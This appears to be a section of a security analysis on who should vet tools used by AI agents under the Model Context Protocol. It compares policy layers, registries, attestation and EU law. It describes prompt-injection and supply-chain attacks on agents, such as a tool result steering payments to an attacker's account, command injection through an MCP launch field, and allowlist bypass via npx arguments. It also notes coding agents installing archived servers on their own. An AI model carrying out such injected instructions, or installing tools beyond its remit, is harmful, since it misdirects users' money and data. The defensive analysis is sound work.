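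Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a budget, which is the set of sinks the value may still reach. When a tool t turns inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the budget of y is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is a limit written in the tool's manifest. A value can lose permitted sinks as it moves through several tools, but it can't gain any. Jiang and colleagues exclude compromised tool servers from their guarantee, because such a server can hide an effect or supply a Pass(t) that is too generous. Hostile tools, they write, need review, sandboxing or isolation at a lower level.

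*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived signed permission for each call after checking, among other things, where the call's sensitive arguments came from. The deployment supplies the policy and the labels. Suresh and Gao warn that their review aids "cannot compensate for an incorrectly trusted source or an over-permissive policy". If the invoice company trusted `lookup_account`, a call containing the attacker's account number would get a valid permission.

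These statements are good evidence that a policy layer of this kind doesn't cover hostile code, but weaker evidence that the deployer should read that code. A narrow threat model makes a guarantee easier to defend, so designers have a reason to exclude hostile tools even where their layer would stop some of them. Jiang and colleagues also don't say who should review the code, and two of their three remedies don't involve reading it.

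The premise that a policy layer cannot reach a tool's code holds fully only for remote tools. A local package is on the deployer's disk, so a policy layer could pass it to a scanner. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit more exactly: a hook in the agent software can observe a proposed call, but not what the processes and remote services behind the tool do.

ChainCaps and AgentCap both have separate rules for each tool, and general rules perform poorly. In Sigdel and Baral's replayed workflows, the strictest general policy stopped 68 per cent of unsafe actions, but the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 36 to 7 per cent. Some tasks failed even without a policy because the researchers had injected faults into many runs. Specific rules are the better choice, but somebody who knows the tool and the task has to write them.

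### What the deployer controls

The strongest argument for having the deployer examine the code is that the deployer controls the tool's credentials. The invoice company decides whether `pay` gets a bank key with no limit or one that covers only small payments to known suppliers. Neither the publisher nor a registry can make that decision for it.

Labels also depend on knowledge that outsiders lack, such as which staff may see a salary sheet. Deployers may not use that knowledge well, though. Jiang and colleagues compared manifests of different quality:

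| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50.0% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and stopped half of the legitimate work. The three figures for blocked attacks are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that few attacks were tested, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. It seriously weakens the claim that deployers can protect themselves. The checklist result is more encouraging, since it suggests that ordinary operators need good instructions more than expertise.

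Even careful policy writers leave gaps. With GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from the tool schemas and task descriptions. They attribute some of the remaining successful attacks to arguments the policy didn't protect and fields it left unlabelled.

The deployer doesn't always pick the tool. Coding agents installed archived servers on their own in the sessions Glow Labs examined, and an employee may add a tool without asking anyone. AGATE lets an operator restrict an agent to tools the operator has declared, so a user's approval can't give the agent more authority. Zhang and colleagues point out that the separation between operator and user disappears when one person is both.

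Refusing a tool or a call also requires software that can enforce the refusal. Zhang and colleagues connected AGATE to three agent programs. In DeepSeek Harness, AGATE could stop a call before the tool ran, but the hook they tested in OpenCode could only record what happened. The maker of the agent software therefore decides whether the deployer can enforce a policy on tool calls. Refusing a tool may also mean losing a useful service, for instance if a bank offers its own tool as the only way to make automatic payments.

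These premises support letting the deployer decide what a tool may access, but they don't show that the deployer can read code. Scanners only partly make up for a lack of that skill, because those that are better at finding malicious tools often flag harmless ones too.

### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

The best-known argument against leaving security to deployers concerns how MCP starts local tools. A client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects that Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, run whatever command they receive.

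ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* describes how OX found the problem. GPT Researcher, a program for automated research, let users enter the command to start their own MCP server. Any operating-system command entered there ran on the machine, even when no MCP server started and the user saw an error. OX reports running commands on six production platforms and estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable.

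OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only what a manifest declares or to accept only commands from a fixed list. One change would then protect every project that uses the SDKs. Anthropic declined. According to ITPro, it told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. Its updated security policy advises caution with such local connections and leaves developers responsible for securing their code. OX replied that "developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same flaw.

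OX's argument about effort is convincing, since it made more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects repaired, and several were still unpatched when it published. Anthropic's point about permission fits a user who edits a configuration file on their own computer, but it fits much less well when a stranger types the command into a web page. The same is true of the code editor Windsurf, where OX reports that a prompt injection caused commands to run without any action by the user.

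Anthropic also has a reasonable point, because an SDK that starts local servers has to start programs, and it can't determine which ones the developer intended. A fixed list of allowed commands may give less protection than OX suggests. OX's own table of vulnerabilities includes Upsonic, an agent framework whose list an attacker could bypass through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`. Developers use both commands to fetch and run packages, so allowing them safely requires checking their arguments too. OX also sells products that detect this kind of configuration, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

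The dispute is about who can choose the program that runs. Users wanted the postmark-mcp package, and the harm was in its code rather than its launch command. It would have passed either of OX's proposed checks if that command had been on the list or in the manifest. Even if Anthropic accepted every recommendation, deployers would still have to decide whether to trust each tool.

OX's reasoning about the work involved does apply to confinement. Model Context Protocol's security policy states that the SDK does not defend a client against a malicious local server, which can run any code once the client has started it. Whoever runs such servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. If the SDKs confined local servers by default, a few maintainers would do work that thousands of deployers now do separately or leave undone. Deployers would still have to approve the folders and hosts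 that each tool needs, but forgetting a setting would block the tool instead of exposing the machine.

### What the published guidance assigns

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project leaves much of the remaining work to the people who build and run systems. The *Security Policy* for its example servers describes the servers as teaching material that is not ready for production. The project's security interest group discusses threats and the admission of servers, but the project leaves step-by-step hardening guides to the makers of individual products.

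The current MCP specification contains some binding security requirements. It requires servers to sanitise their outputs, for example, though the protocol has no way of checking that they do. Mohiuddin writes that the specification contains no such requirements, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, but that is too strong for the current version.

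The revision of 28 July 2026 moved more decisions away from the protocol, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. SiliconANGLE, reporting an analysis by the internet company Akamai, gives the example of session handling. The protocol no longer keeps permanent sessions, so a server hands the state of a task to the client and gets it back later. The server's developer must check that nobody has changed it in between. This adds work for developers and operators but doesn't change who examines a tool's code.

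Other organizations divide the work differently. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls for clearer protocol specifications and better validation tools as well as careful implementation. This supports OX's view that the protocol's makers share the responsibility. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes security advice, tells developers of language-model applications to vet their suppliers, including the suppliers' terms and privacy policies.

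### Registries, marketplaces and makers of agent software

If 1,000 companies use the same package, it is wasteful for each of them to read it. A registry could do so once for all of them, and could withdraw the package if it found a problem. The parties differ in what they can read and whom they can protect:

| Party | Can it read the tool body? | Does it know who may see the deployer's data? | Whom can it protect? |
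|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Yes | No | All users of the tool |
| Registry or marketplace | Yes, if it hosts the package | No | Mainly future users |
| Maker of agent software | Yes, for tools it bundles or reviews | No | Users of that software |
| Deployer | Only if the code is available and someone has the skill | Yes | Itself and its customers |

Registries currently do little to check the code of the servers they list. OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. OX still advises deployers to install servers only from official directories. Doing so helps them avoid imitations of well-known packages, but a listing should not count as a code review unless the registry explains what it checked.

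The tampered Claude Code extension is a strong case for giving marketplaces more responsibility. Cursor controlled the marketplace that distributed it and was far better placed than its users to notice that somebody had replaced the files.

A registry can't take over the whole task, though, because its operators don't know which bank account belongs to the paper supplier or whether an outside text-recognition service may receive a salary sheet. The registry could certify that `lookup_account` contacts only its publisher's server, but the invoice company would still have to decide whether that publisher may see its invoices.

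*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes an extension to MCP that could connect an outside review with the deployer's decision. The extension includes a clearance assertion for each server, a program that verifies the assertion, and a list of the tools the server may offer. The paper leaves clearance for individual tools, time limits on assertions, and ways to revoke them for future work. Revocation matters most in a case like postmark-mcp, where 15 harmless versions came before the malicious one.

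### Remote tools and attested execution

None of the deployer's options for reading code work when a tool runs on its publisher's servers, as most of the MCP servers in OX's later count did. One possible solution is remote attestation, in which a trusted component measures the software on a machine, typically by hashing it, and signs the result so that someone elsewhere can check which program is running.

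Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, apply this to individual tool calls. They start from a gap in OAuth, a standard that lets a client access a service on a user's behalf. OAuth can establish that the invoice agent may use a remote `lookup_account`, but it doesn't establish that the program answering today is the one the company approved last month. In their design, a protected call would go as follows:

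1. The company's agent software fixes the limits of the call, including the tool, the supplier it concerns and any other services that may take part.
2. A verifier checks recent evidence about the publisher's program and signs its findings.
3. An issuer combines those findings with the OAuth authorisation in a lease, a short-lived permission tied to the company's key, the expected program and the limits of the call.
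4. A gate on the publisher's side checks the lease immediately before the tool's code runs. It refuses the call if the program has changed, the evidence is too old or the request exceeds the limits.

The intended guarantee for an execution E_t under limits I_t is

Allow(E_t) ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload(wid, s, τ, ρ) ∧ WithinBounds(E_t, I_t),

where wid identifies the program, s is its measured state, τ is the time of the evidence and ρ is the policy that the program must meet.

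The complete design blocked all 190 attacks in the main component test. Without the verifier and the check that ties the lease to the program, it missed 30 that involved compromised, substituted or mismatched programs. Ding and colleagues also varied the maximum age of the evidence. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the gate stopped every attempt to exploit the delay between check and call. At 500 milliseconds it stopped 60 per cent, and at five seconds it stopped none. The exact figures depend on the delays in the test, but they show why checking a server once, when the agent connects, is not enough.

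Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks and simulated the attestation in their main tests. A separate test used a software version of a trusted platform module, a chip that can sign measurements of a computer's software. That test showed that the connection works, but not that hardware backed every property of the tool's program.

The design also depends on a gate run by the publisher or the platform it uses. The guarantee doesn't cover calls that the publisher sends around the gate. ACLE-MCP is therefore better suited to cases where someone has broken into an honest publisher's server than to cases where the publisher is the attacker.

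Even with an honest gate, attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the approved version of `lookup_account` copies invoices, the gate will still confirm that the approved version is running. The gate would also miss an altered entry in the supplier table unless the measurement covered the table. Aun and colleagues similarly note that attestation helps decide whether an action may happen, but not which data it carries.

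Attestation would be most useful together with an outside audit. The publisher could show its source code to an auditor, who would rebuild the program and record its hash. The deployer could then require that hash for every call without seeing the code. This would give remote tools something close to version pinning, though the deployer would have to trust the auditor, the verifier and the gate.

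### Legal duties

European law gives some of the duties to companies that sell software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. Under the Act as adopted, most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

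A firm that sells an invoice agent with `lookup_account` built in would normally be a manufacturer under the Act, but a company that assembles the same agent for its own staff would not, because it doesn't place a product on the market. Both are deployers, so knowing that a company is a deployer isn't enough to determine whether it has the legal duty.

Due diligence under the Act doesn't always mean reading source code. Its recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it needs further security tests. These checks would have helped against the archived MCP servers, but they would probably have missed postmark-mcp before OSV listed it. A third party's remote tool is a less clear case than a package, because the agent's seller may not have designed or installed it.

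Data protection law applies to companies that only use an agent. If a remote tool processes personal data on the company's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to choose a provider that offers sufficient guarantees and to have a contract with it. This duty holds even if the tool's code is secret. If the company can't get adequate guarantees, it has to keep personal data away from the tool.

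For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only natural persons. The invoice company therefore couldn't use it to recover a misdirected payment and would have to rely on its contracts or on general law.

### What a deployer can do without reading code

A deployer can wrap a tool it can't inspect in a small piece of its own code. The invoice company might write a wrapper called `find_account`, which sends the outside tool only a supplier's name and tax number. It accepts one well-formed account number in reply and discards everything else. The model then never receives the sentence about the auditors or the string with two accounts. It also receives the company's description of the tool instead of the publisher's. For the people who use an agent, the security guide by rkalani1 similarly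 recommends a description reviewed by the host application's own team where possible. The wrapper must run in a separate process from the tool. It can't detect a false account number that has the right form.

Services need to limit the credentials they accept. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. That restricts the agent, but a compromised `pay` tool with its own unlimited bank key could still make payments without a permission, so the bank has to limit the key itself. Giving every tool a separate key also lets the company cancel one without stopping the others, and the bank's records show which tool's key was used.

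Confinement should come first for local tools, since it more than halved the number of runs with leaks in Aun and colleagues' comparison and requires no judgement about the code. OX similarly advises running servers in a sandbox and withholding full disk access and command execution unless the tool needs them. The company can start by blocking all hosts, then permit those that legitimate tasks turn out to need. If a blocked connection shows that `lookup_account` tried to contact a host its publisher can't explain, the company has a reason to remove the tool without reading its code.

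For remote tools, a contract has to cover some of what the deployer can't control. It can require the publisher to announce changes to the code, delete inputs after each call, name its subcontractors, allow an audit and pay for losses. The publisher can break these promises without the deployer noticing, so the deployer also needs its own records of what it sent and received. Aun and colleagues' design includes witnesses, which make it possible to prove a fault in a tool release by replaying it. That works for releases the deployer can run, but not for code that stays on the publisher's server. A contract is also of little use if the deployer can't identify the publisher or the publisher has no money.

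New tools should start with the label "untrusted" and no clearance for confidential data. The deployer can then add clearance for one task at a time. For tools without a complete manifest, ChainCaps can search names and descriptions for words that suggest a sink and block unknown ones. The search found every sink in Jiang and colleagues' collection but also flagged many harmless tools. A hostile publisher could avoid these words, so the search can't replace the default.

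Strict defaults will block some legitimate work. ChainCaps stopped 45 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless scenarios, and 20 per cent when it cleared the accumulated restrictions at the start of each task. A deployer under pressure may then mark the whole tool as trusted, which would let the attacker's account number through. The file of confirmed supplier accounts described earlier is safer because it lets ordinary payments through while the tool stays untrusted.
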